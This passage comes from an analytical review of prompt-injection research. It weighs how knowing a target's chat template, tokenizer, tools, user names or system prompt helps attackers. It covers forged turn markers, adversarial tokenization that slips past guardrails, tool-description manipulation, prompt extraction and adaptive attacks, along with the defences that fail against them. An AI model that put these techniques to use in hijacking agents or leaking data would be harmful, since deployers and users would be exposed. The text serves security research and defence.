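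| Grok-2 | 16.4% | 6.3% | 16.6% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.2% | 11.3% | 45.7% | 5.2% | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Comparing attacks that use no template, the wrong template and the right one is a fair test of whether knowing the template helps, and the results strongly favour knowing it. On InjecAgent, a wrong template was on average slightly worse than none, and against Llama-4 it halved the success rate. On AgentDojo, a wrong template raised the success rate by about three percentage points, and the right one raised it by another 24. An attacker who has misidentified the shop's base model might therefore do better with plain text.

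Some templates from other models worked almost as well as the target's own. On InjecAgent, attacks on Qwen-3 succeeded 35.8% of the time with Kimi-K2's template and 39.4% with Qwen-3's own. Both templates use the same marker to end a turn, so an attacker who confuses the two models still gets part of the template right.

To measure how similar two templates were, Chang and colleagues fed the markers of both to a smaller model from the target's family and computed the cosine similarity of the hidden states. For Qwen-3, the ranking from most to least similar was Kimi-K2, GPT-oss, Llama-4, GLM-4.5 and Grok-2. Success on AgentDojo fell in nearly the same order, at 47.0%, 36.0%, 27.3%, 15.4% and 19.2% respectively. On InjecAgent, success did not decline gradually with similarity. Kimi-K2's template worked, but the other four all succeeded between 3.0% and 4.1% of the time. Similarity seems to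 help most on AgentDojo, where Qwen-3 was already easier to mislead.

The three closed models in the study have secret templates, so the attacker had to borrow one from an open model. On AgentDojo, the most effective of the seven templates against each closed model came from the same company's open model: GPT-oss's reached 40.1% on GPT-4o, Grok-2's reached 37.0% on Grok-3, and Gemma-3's reached 10.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The plain command had reached between 6.4% and 8.2%. On InjecAgent, against each model, a template from another company did better than the same company's. The most effective one against Grok-3 was Google's Gemma-3 template, at 50.9%, compared with 19.7% for Grok-2's.

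An attacker who can't identify the model can also combine several templates. Chang and colleagues replaced each marker with the corresponding markers of all six open models, one after another. Against Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4, this mixture consistently beat the plain command on AgentDojo, and its results varied less than those of a single template picked at random. It worked best when the markers most similar to the target's were outermost, and adding more templates made little difference.

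The mixture always included the target's own template, so the experiment did not test models whose templates were missing from the attacker's list. If a company built its system on a popular open model, the list would probably include the right template, and the attacker could skip the fingerprinting. However, a review containing six sets of template markers is conspicuous to anyone who reads it.

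### How models decide who is speaking

A forged marker with the right reserved number is the same token as a real one, so models can be expected to obey it. Borrowed templates sometimes work too. This may be because models infer who wrote a passage largely from how it sounds, regardless of its markers, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

To test this, they took ordinary web text and placed the same passages after the markers of each role in turn. They then trained a linear probe, like the ones Tan and colleagues used on jailbreaks, to tell from the model's hidden state which role's markers surrounded a token. Because the text was identical throughout, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, they call the probe's estimate its *Userness*:

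$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

The researchers then marked messages written by real users as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% on four open models, whereas it should have fallen to nearly zero if the markers determined it.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness predicts successful attacks. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to send a secret file to an outside server. Some templates stated that the text came from the user, some copied the chat markers of other models, and others varied the layout. Each template appeared in a web page the agent had been asked to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the group of templates with the lowest Userness succeeded 2% of the time and the group with the highest succeeded 70% of the time. They measured Userness only on the fixed command, before the model had written anything.

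This is good evidence for the explanation, though a template that raises Userness may also make the command more persuasive in some other way. However, Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted success among templates claiming the same role. They probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

The finding also affects how much a chat template helps an attacker. Templates that simply declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness, and anyone can write such a declaration without knowing the base model. Chang and colleagues' plain command included no such declaration, so an uninformed attacker could probably do better than that baseline. But their plain conversation did label its speakers, and on InjecAgent it still scored about 45 points lower than the version with real markers.

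Knowing a base model's style of reasoning can also help an attacker. Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer. Ye and colleagues gave another model a few examples of a target's reasoning and had it justify a harmful request in the same style. They then put this justification in the user's message. On six OpenAI models this worked about 60% of the time, even when the justification was absurd, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. Rewriting the same arguments in a neutral style reduced success from 61% to 10%. The shop's attacker could collect examples by running the base model. A test with another model's style would show whether the attacker needs to imitate the base model's in particular.

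Newer models remain vulnerable to forged turns. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that puts invented user messages with imitation markers into tool results. In the paper's own set of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

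They also used AgentDojo's office tasks, where a model may refuse the attacker's command even when its real user gives it, and tested the commands both ways. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected commands and 28.6% of the same commands from the user, so it hardly distinguished between them. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished between them better, carrying out 43.2% of the injected commands and 65.5% of the user's. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, but a real tool might remove some of them.

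Edelman and colleagues found that all their models relied on a mixture of writing style and marker-like structure, in different proportions. Training can fix one weakness without the other. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist messages that only sounded like the user's, imitation markers still fooled it. This gap may explain why models that resist many other injections accept a forged turn.

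### What the tokenizer gives away

A tokenizer's fixed vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same text. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, give the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. The tokenizer always splits a text the same way, so the model sees only that split in training. It can still understand other splits, but its understanding gradually worsens the more they differ from the usual one.

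Geh and colleagues asked whether refusals survive an unusual cut. Their search aims for an agreeable opening, as GCG does, but at each step it tries all the small changes to how a harmful request is cut and leaves the text alone. They scored the answers on AdvBench from 0 to 1 for how relevant and compliant they were:

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
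| Unusual cut | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| GCG suffix | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| AutoDAN with an unusual cut | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

The unusual tokenisation was the best single attack on Llama 3, but AutoDAN beat it on the other two models. The attack is another case of mismatched generalisation. Geh and colleagues suspect that safety training uses too little data to carry over from the standard tokenisation to others, whereas the much larger pretraining, which teaches the model what words mean, does carry over.

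The same cuts also got more requests past guardrails that shared a tokenizer with the target. Llama Guard, which uses Llama 3's tokenizer, missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests normally and 16.2% with the unusual cuts, though nobody had optimised the cuts against it. ShieldGemma, which uses Gemma 2's tokenizer, was already a weak guardrail, and its miss rate rose from 53.3% to 63.3%.

A customer of the bicycle shop can't use any of this, because they can send only text, which the shop's server cuts into tokens in the usual way. The attack requires an interface that accepts token numbers, or a copy of the model on the attacker's own computer. The method in *The Tokens Remember* (2026) requires the same access. It feeds unusual cuts to a model whose stored facts someone has edited, to recover the answers it gave before. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) argues that cutting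 text somewhat randomly makes models harder to fool in this way.

An attacker limited to text can instead change a word's spelling so that the tokenizer splits it unusually. TokenBreak, a 2025 attack from the security company HiddenLayer, uses spellings that a guardrail classifier misclassifies but the target model still interprets correctly. Classifiers in the same family generally use the same type of tokenizer, so an attacker who learns a classifier's family can predict whether the attack will work. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, which is a reason to want independent measurements.

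A vocabulary can also contain tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data, and these can make the model behave erratically. Players of Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023 in which people attacked one another's prompts, used such a token against the game's model. Each vocabulary has its own rare tokens, so a token that disrupts one model may not affect another.

### Taking the markers away from the attacker

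The simplest defence against forged turns is to search incoming text for the template's markers and delete them. Chang and colleagues got around this by changing one character in ten at random, and the attack still succeeded more often than the plain command on all three models they tried. Some markers may have been left intact, since a twelve-character marker has about a 28% chance of avoiding any changes. When they replaced the letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, the attack's advantage almost disappeared. Its success rate on Qwen-3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for plain text.

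Filtering also damages legitimate text. Yang and colleagues gave models 200 tasks, such as copying a technical log, that involved passages containing markers. Without any defence, the models completed 8.5% of the tasks correctly, because a real marker in the output ends the model's turn. Deleting the markers reduced this to 2.2%. The bicycle shop could accept that loss, but it would be too great for a company whose assistant helps programmers debug chat software.

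A less destructive option is to keep the characters and encode them as ordinary text. How much this helps depends on whether the model was responding to the marker's reserved token ID or to its characters, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reported that splitting the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%.

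Zhan and colleagues disputed that result with a more careful comparison. Encoding a marker as text also makes the input longer, so they added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the control condition. The value of the reserved number is then

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{reserved, same length}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{ordinary text}}$$

On InjecAgent, $\Delta$ was between 39 and 66 percentage points for Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. It was only 8 points for Qwen3-8B, because the model recognised the forged turn from its text while reasoning. $\Delta$ rose to 50 points when reasoning was switched off. The earlier test could not show a difference because its model made the attacker's call almost every time.

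Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes markers as text, but it works only on tokens the developer has declared special. Many developers don't declare the markers for tool calls and tool results, which an attacker needs when planting text in a tool's output. Yang and colleagues found that 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers still let a user forge at least one marker with the option on. The share was 84.7% for the Qwen family and zero for models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The shop's exposure therefore depends on its base model, and an attacker can look this up in the public files.

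Yang and colleagues' own defence, *nameless tokenization*, removes the route from text to reserved numbers altogether. The software that fills in the template writes the numbers directly, and a separate encoder with no entry for the markers handles all messages and tool results. If $C$ is the set of reserved numbers and $E_c(t)$ is what this encoder produces from a text $t$, then

$$E_c(t) \cap C = \emptyset$$

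for every text an attacker could write. The model needs no retraining, and on the ordinary tasks it received exactly the same tokens as before. On the passages with markers, accuracy rose to 59.9%.

The guarantee concerns the numbers, and its effect on attacks was uneven. Yang and colleagues tested five models whose system prompts contained only a simple task. The attacker's text came inside the user's message and told the model to print a certain string:

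| How the attacker introduced the command | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% |

The success rate of forged user turns fell by only seven points, and that of forged system turns rose. Without its reserved token IDs, a forged system turn is part of the user's message, and these models usually followed the instructions in that message.

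These models were very easy to mislead, which may explain why the effect on user turns was small and seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Nameless tokenization cut this to 50.0%, a drop of 48 points, which is within the range that Zhan and colleagues found. On Ministral-3-8B, the rate fell from 99.0% to 23.3%. The added sentence made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, which obeyed almost every injection with or without the defence.

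An attacker with the base model's weights can also get around these defences by replacing a reserved marker with an ordinary token that the model represents with a similar list of numbers. Zhan and colleagues found such tokens in three of the four model families, and on Llama-3.1, substituting the closest one restored the attack. Nameless tokenization would not block these tokens, because they are ordinary text.

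Changing the model can protect it better but also make it less accurate. Yang and colleagues also tested a model that another group had trained with ASIDE, a method that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. Almost no attack succeeded, but accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without ASIDE.

The shop could also leave the model unchanged and monitor its hidden states. Edelman and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which role the model assigns to each passage, and raised an alarm when the model appeared to assign part of a tool's output to the user. The probes separated forged turns from clean conversations almost perfectly, although their training data was random tokens and contained no attacks. They require access to the model's internals, which the shop has because it runs the model itself.

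## Knowing an agent's instructions, tools and users

Someone who plants text for an agent, a model that acts through tools, has to predict what the agent can do and what its user has asked for, as well as how its input is formatted. For example, a planted review could contain a forged customer message that the bicycle shop's assistant mistakes for a real one. If the message tells the assistant to call a refund function that the shop never built, the assistant can't issue the refund.

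### What a planted instruction has to get right

The supposed sender of a planted instruction has to be plausible. The assistant should treat a review as information rather than as instructions, so an instruction planted in one usually claims to come from somebody with more authority, such as the customer. The claim may be more convincing if it uses the customer's real name.

The assistant must also have the tools to carry out the instruction. An order to email a customer's address to a stranger is useless against an assistant that can't send email. An attacker who knows which tools the assistant has can choose a goal it can achieve with them.

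The injected request should also fit what the user is doing. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) planted instructions that told a simulated banking agent to email personal data to the attacker. The attacks succeeded more often when the user's task involved account details or security settings than when it involved transferring money, presumably because a request for data stands out less in a conversation already about data.

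Some attacks require the attacker to predict the user's request. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes planted text that makes the user's request and the start of a web page look like a worked example, so the model takes what follows as the real task. This attack is easiest against systems that send the same public request every time. In the shop, an attacker could easily guess a request to summarise a lock's reviews, but not a question about a squeaking brake.

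Attackers can learn much of this from public sources. The shop's help page may mention that the assistant issues refunds, and a few ordinary questions will show which details it asks for first. Tool marketplaces display descriptions of their tools. A program that runs on the user's computer may contain the agent's instructions. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a prompt that others recovered by decompiling the published package of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

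The system prompt can supply several of these facts at once. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent system prompts contain tool definitions, the steps the agent should follow and its safety rules. Some of the prompts tested in the paper came from public collections of leaked ones. If the deployer has published the prompt or somebody has posted a leaked copy, the attacker only has to read it.

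### Naming the user and the model

The AgentDojo benchmark, which Chang and colleagues used to test forged chat markers, also directly tests how much knowing names helps an attacker. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 cases.

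In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. A program then checks what has changed in the simulated accounts and inboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Their main attack poses as an important message from the user, asking the model to do another task before the original one. The full version addresses the model by name and gives the user's name as the sender. They tried it on GPT-4o with right names, wrong names and no names. Alizadeh and colleagues later repeated the test on the same model with their requests for personal data:

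| How the message names the two parties | Debenedetti and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.79% |

In the 2024 test, knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points. With 629 cases, chance can move each of these rates by about four points in either direction, so the gain may not be real. The loss from a wrong name, about 22 points, is much too large to be chance. An agent working for Bob has a reason to think that a stranger wrote a message from "Jane", though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

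An attacker who is unsure of a name can therefore do better by leaving it out. Suppose a guess is right with probability $q$. Guessing beats naming nobody only if

$$q \cdot s_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\cdot s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{s_{\text{none}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where each $s$ is the success rate with that kind of name. On the 2024 figures, a guess at the user's name would have to be right about 99% of the time. No guess at the model's name would be worth making, because even the right name did slightly worse than none.

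The 2025 figures are kinder to the guesser. For the model's name, the break-even point is

$$\frac{12.69 - 11.1}{14.25 - 11.1} \approx 0.50$$

so the attacker has to be right about half the time. For the user's name, the same calculation gives about a third. LLMmap identified the right model often enough in both of its tests to pass the first threshold.

These thresholds rest on very few cases. Alizadeh and colleagues don't say how many cases their table covers, but they had 16 banking tasks and four versions of the planted request. If they ran every combination once, there were 64 cases, and the 1.59 points lost to a wrong name amount to about one case. One more failure would have moved the break-even point for the model's name to about two thirds, and one fewer would have moved it to zero. The 2024 test is a better guide to how much a wrong name weakens the attack, at least for this model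 and this wording.

The shop's attacker would probably leave out the customer's name anyway, since many customers will read the same review. The model's name is the same for all of them, but an attacker who knows the model can make better use of that knowledge by using its chat template. In Chang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the template raised the success rate far more than either name did here.

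The wording and position of the message also made more difference than the names. The important-message text worked clearly better than three simpler wordings, and choosing the best of the four for each case raised the success rate by about another ten points. Text near the end of a tool's output worked best, succeeding up to 70% of the time on average. In the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled a large share of what the agent read, 92% of attacks succeeded. In the travel environment, no attack got the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two.

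An attacker who knows which tools a user's task requires can pick an easier goal, one that needs only those tools. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's, so an agent that limited itself to those tools would still have had all the ones the attack required.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found weak attacks, programming errors and flawed measures of success in several agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo. In its tests on a larger version of AgentDojo with 949 cases, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 57.69% of the time without defences, but none succeeded when a second model removed suspicious text from tool outputs. Knowing the right names can't help an attacker whose message is removed before it reaches the agent. Both name tests used a model from 2024, and newer models may react differently to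 a wrong name.

### Getting an agent to choose a tool

An attacker can plant text in a tool's description. Suppose the shop's assistant can use any of five delivery-price calculators from an online marketplace. It chooses between them by reading their names, descriptions and lists of inputs, all of which their makers wrote. A maker who gets paid per use has a reason to write a description that agents prefer.

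Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, automated this. The attacker can change a tool's name and description, together called $t$ here, but not the inputs it accepts. The aim is to find

$$\arg\max_{t} \sum_{q \in Q} P\big(\text{the agent calls } t \mid \mathcal{T} \cup \{t\},\, q\big)$$

where $Q$ is a set of user requests and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of rival tools. A language model working for the attacker proposes a name and description, the agent handles the requests, and the attacker's model sees how often the agent chose the tool. It then writes a new version. After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the version that agents chose most often.

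The tests covered ten kinds of task, such as weather forecasts and checking email addresses. Each had five suitable tools, so an agent without preferences would choose each one 20% of the time. To measure the value of knowledge, Sneh and colleagues varied what the attacker could see while attacking an agent that ran on DeepSeek's chat model:

| What the attacker knew | How often the agent chose the tool |
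|---|---|
| No attack | 20.2% |
| Usage statistics only | about 60% |
| Example requests, but no rival tools | about 73% |
| Rival tools and two example requests | about 74% |
| Rival tools and ten example requests | 81.6% |

Knowing the requests and the rival tools added about 20 points to an attack that had already tripled the tool's share. Sneh and colleagues call the second row the "no knowledge" setting, but the attacker can still tell from usage statistics whether each new description worked. Someone who plants a review gets no comparable feedback.

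A cruder method makes that knowledge look less valuable. Sneh and colleagues also added the same short sales pitch to every description, praising the tool and claiming that many people trusted it. The pitch requires no knowledge of requests, rivals or usage, yet it beat fully informed ToolTweak on five of the six models. On Grok 3 Mini, the pitch reached 89.5% and ToolTweak 50.7%. The exception was DeepSeek, where ToolTweak beat the pitch, which was the best uninformed attack at 68.7%, by 13 points. That lead may be slightly inflated, because ToolTweak's figure is the best of several rounds and the pitch was tried only once.

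The order reversed when the agent's model first rewrote every description in neutral language. ToolTweak then beat the pitch on all six models, including by 48.6% to 30.2% on DeepSeek and 63.3% to 37.5% on GPT-OSS. An attacker who could practise against the rewriting did even better.

ToolTweak's advantage after rewriting might come from knowing the requests and rivals, or it might come from the tool names. ToolTweak had altered both names and descriptions, while the sales pitch had altered only the description, and the rewriting left names alone. Names influence the choice. When two tools were identical except for a 1 or a 2 in their names, Qwen2.5-7B chose number 1 in 72.6% of trials. Rewriting the names as well would show how much of ToolTweak's lead depends on them.

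Knowing which model runs the agent may also help. In most of these tests, the attacker and the agent used the same model. When Sneh and colleagues mixed them, the most effective description for DeepSeek, Gemini or GPT-OSS was usually the one written by that same model. But each model had also refined its descriptions on itself, so they were tuned to that target as well as written by a model with the same preferences. Agents running on DeepSeek were easy to influence whichever model wrote the description, choosing the tool about 60% of the time on average.

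### Reading out the data behind a tool

Tool descriptions can also help an attacker who is only a user. Suppose a rival of the bicycle shop wants to copy the repair database behind its assistant. The rival can't query the database directly and has to ask the assistant, which may consult a different tool. Even if the assistant picks the right tool, it may reduce a detailed question to a single keyword and retrieve the same few records again.

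Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolSiphon to deal with both problems. To steer the agent towards the target tool, it looks for phrases that describe this tool and no other. It scores each phrase $c$ in the target's description by

$$m(c) = \text{sim}\big(c,\, d(T^{*})\big) - \max_{g}\, \text{sim}(c, g)$$

where $d(T^{*})$ is the target's description, $g$ ranges over phrases from similar tools' descriptions, and sim measures closeness in meaning. The attacker's questions use the phrases with the highest scores. They also reuse names and other details from earlier answers, which are more likely to survive the reduction to keywords and lead to new records.

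Zang and colleagues compared two attackers who both knew roughly what the target tool did. The first also had descriptions of the agent's other tools, while the second used a language model to invent five plausible alternatives to the target tool. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and had ten tools, two of which resembled the target. Each attacker could ask 200 questions about a collection of 200 records. On average over six datasets, the attacker with the real descriptions recovered 74.3% of the records, and the one with invented descriptions recovered 66.3%.

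The real descriptions therefore added eight points, and educated guesses provided most of the same benefit. The choice of method mattered more. The strongest competing attack recovered 47.0% of the records with the descriptions and 42.2% without them, so ToolSiphon outperformed it even with less knowledge.

Inaccurate descriptions reduced recovery more than missing ones. Zang and colleagues shortened the descriptions or randomly deleted or replaced 30% of their words, and measured the effect on three of the datasets. In the worst case, the better-informed attacker's recovery fell from 71.7% to 53.0%, below the 65.3% recovered by an attacker who had an accurate description of the target and none of the others. The second attacker's recovery also fell, to 52.3%, when the target's description was poor.

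On the same three datasets, the agent's answers helped the attacker find more records than the descriptions did. With neither, the attack recovered 16.7% of the records. Using only the descriptions raised this to 29.0%, while using only details from earlier answers raised it to 56.7%. But the text recovered using only earlier answers matched the original records poorly, probably because much of it came from other tools. The attacker needed the answers to keep finding new material, but it also needed the descriptions to keep drawing that material from the intended tool.

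ToolSiphon doesn't give a user access to records they aren't allowed to see. If the shop's order-lookup tool returns only a customer's own orders, the attacker can reconstruct only those.

### How often attackers can extract a system prompt

Users have been getting chatbots to reveal their system prompts for years. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two cases from 2023 in which people extracted the instructions of Snapchat's My AI and of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including Bing Chat's codename, Sydney. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. The study found that 92.2% of them were vulnerable to extraction.

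Zheng and colleagues claim to have extracted the instructions of all 41 commercial models they tested. Their program, JustAsk, chooses among 28 ways of asking, such as role-play, translation or a long conversation that approaches the subject gradually. It favours approaches that have worked on the target but sometimes tries ones it has used less. It had 20 attempts on each model. Extraction took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation on closed models and 1.3 on models fine-tuned by the community.

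For most of these models, however, nobody outside the company could check the result against the real prompt. Zheng and colleagues instead counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different approaches produced text with an average similarity of at least 0.7. This would filter out made-up prompts that changed between attempts, but it could accept one that the model repeated consistently.

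That possibility matters because they reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. A model that a program calls directly may have no system prompt from a deployer. If asked for one, it could consistently produce the general principles it learned in training, such as being helpful and harmless. The extracted texts mostly contained such principles. About a quarter of the models also named the wrong developer, as some did in LLMmap's tests.

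The evidence is better for Claude Code. The prompt that JustAsk extracted from one part of it had a similarity of 0.94 to the copy recovered from the program's package. Claude Code's main agent had revealed its own instructions, 6,973 tokens long, when plainly asked. In a separate test on four models with known prompts, telling a model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, while describing the usual extraction tricks to it reduced the quality by 18.4%.

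Li, Lin and colleagues found that system prompts are harder to extract from more complex systems. They ran an older attack on 150 system prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of 4,000 or more. The extracted copies were less accurate when the prompts were longer and more structured, and when the system showed only its final answer, not its reasoning or tool calls. A high success rate on simple custom chatbots therefore doesn't reliably predict success on a large agent.

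They also showed that a similarity score can mislead. In their example, an agent's real prompt has it read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A false copy in which the agent *must refuse* to do these things scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording. A copy with the right meaning in a different format scored 27. An attacker who relied on the first copy would wrongly believe that the agent refuses these tasks.

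### Whether the extracted text helps a later attack

Researchers have tested ways to extract prompts far more often than how much an extracted prompt helps an attacker. Li, Lin and colleagues propose measuring *adversarial utility*, the difference that the extracted prompt makes to the success rate of a later attack, such as a prompt injection. By this measure, their extraction method improved on earlier ones by an average of 6.0% on a chatbot and 30.5% on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. Better copies seem to lead to better attacks, which suggests that the contents of the prompt are useful to an attacker, especially against agents. But these figures compare one extracted copy with another, so they don't measure the gain over having no copy.

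The other evidence consists mainly of individual cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes how attackers could use information in the leaked prompt of Windsurf, an AI programming tool, to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and obtain private configuration files. In a second case, crafted messages could both make an email assistant reveal its prompt and get around its controls, though they might have got around the controls even if the prompt had stayed secret.

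A leaked prompt could also show a jailbreaker which exceptions to claim, as a usage policy can. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows detailed answers in an educational context.

Even a comparison of attackers with and without the prompt would not show which part of the prompt had helped. If the advantage came from the list of tools, hiding the prompt might achieve little, because attackers might learn about most of the tools from a help page or by watching the agent work. To find out, researchers could give one group the whole prompt and another only the tool list.

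## Attacking with knowledge of the defence

Suppose the bicycle shop's engineers train their assistant to ignore instructions hidden in product reviews. To check the training, they try fifty prompt injections that other people have published, and the assistant ignores all of them. An attacker who knows about the training could still look for a new injection that works.

### Static and adaptive evaluation

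The shop's test is a *static* evaluation, in which nobody changes the attacks to suit the defence. In an *adaptive* evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks to get past it. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), the static attacker may know things such as an agent's tool names and general behaviour, but not which defence the agent has.

A defence can pass a static test by learning what the test's attacks look like. R2D2, for example, learned to refuse requests with GCG-style suffixes but not prompts with a different structure.

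Static tests are also a poor measure of a defence when the undefended model already resists most published attacks. Shaw ran 43 prompt injections against an undefended agent built on a recent OpenAI model, and only one worked, so almost any defence added to that agent would look nearly perfect. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per condition. Some tests have simpler faults. In the benchmark that Shaw audited before building this one, 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent, but each still counted as an attempt.

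According to Shaw's summary, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that defences which look strong in static tests routinely fail against attacks optimised with knowledge of those defences.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of result for the same models. They used three methods to train Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers to a text containing an injection and trains it to prefer the answer that follows the user's instructions. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, gives each answer a single score. SecOPD, their own method, scores each token by how likely the original model would be to write it if the injection weren't there.

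They then attacked each model in three ways. The first, a static attack, used six fixed wordings and counted as a success if any of them worked. The second imitated Qwen's chat markers with similar tokens. For the third, called PISmith, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and gave it ten tries per task.

| Model | Six fixed wordings | Imitation markers | Trained attacker |
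|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

A developer who had run only the first two tests on Meta-SecAlign would have thought it fairly safe. The trained attacker had more tries, but that explains only part of its higher success rate. If the six fixed wordings were independent and equally good, at least one of ten such wordings would succeed about 43% of the time, less than half the trained attacker's 94%.

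The results also show that knowing the target's format and being able to practise against it are separate advantages for an adaptive attacker. The attack with imitation markers required knowledge of the target's chat format and of how it represents tokens, but did not use the model's answers. PISmith learned only from the model's answers, without access to its weights. Against Meta-SecAlign, practice helped far more than knowledge of the format, so an attacker who can query a defended model many times may not need a description of the defence.

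### Starting from the undefended model

Some inside knowledge makes the practice more effective. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (first released in May 2025), Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues describe Checkpoint-GCG, a method that uses a record of how the developer trained the defence. They intended it for an auditor who tests a model on the developer's behalf before release.

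They audited two defences, StruQ and the newer SecAlign, which was later refined into Meta-SecAlign. StruQ separates the user's request from outside data and trains the model on examples in which it obeys only the request. Both methods start with an undefended model and change its weights in many small steps. A copy of the weights saved along the way is called a *checkpoint*.

GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, has trouble with the finished model. It makes small changes to a suffix, so it needs a starting suffix that small changes can improve. It usually starts with a row of exclamation marks. On a well-defended model, this leaves the probability of the output the attacker wants close to zero, and the search often gets stuck.

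On the undefended model, the same search nearly always succeeds. The auditor therefore begins with that model, finds a suffix that works, and carries it over to the next checkpoint. Training has changed the weights only slightly in between, so the suffix may still work or need only a small repair. The auditor repeats this until the search reaches the finished model. If $s_i^{*}$ is the best suffix found on the $i$-th checkpoint, the search on the next one starts from

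$$s_{i+1}^{(0)} = s_i^{*}$$

The auditor doesn't need every checkpoint. For SecAlign on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues used 102 of the 898, chosen from the points where training changed the weights most.

In the main test, the planted text told the model to print a certain word, and an attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. Each suffix was 20 tokens long. The first condition was ordinary GCG on the finished model with 500 steps. The second gave ordinary GCG as many steps as the checkpoint search had needed in total on the same prompt. The third was the checkpoint search. Each figure covers 50 prompts:

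| Defence | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

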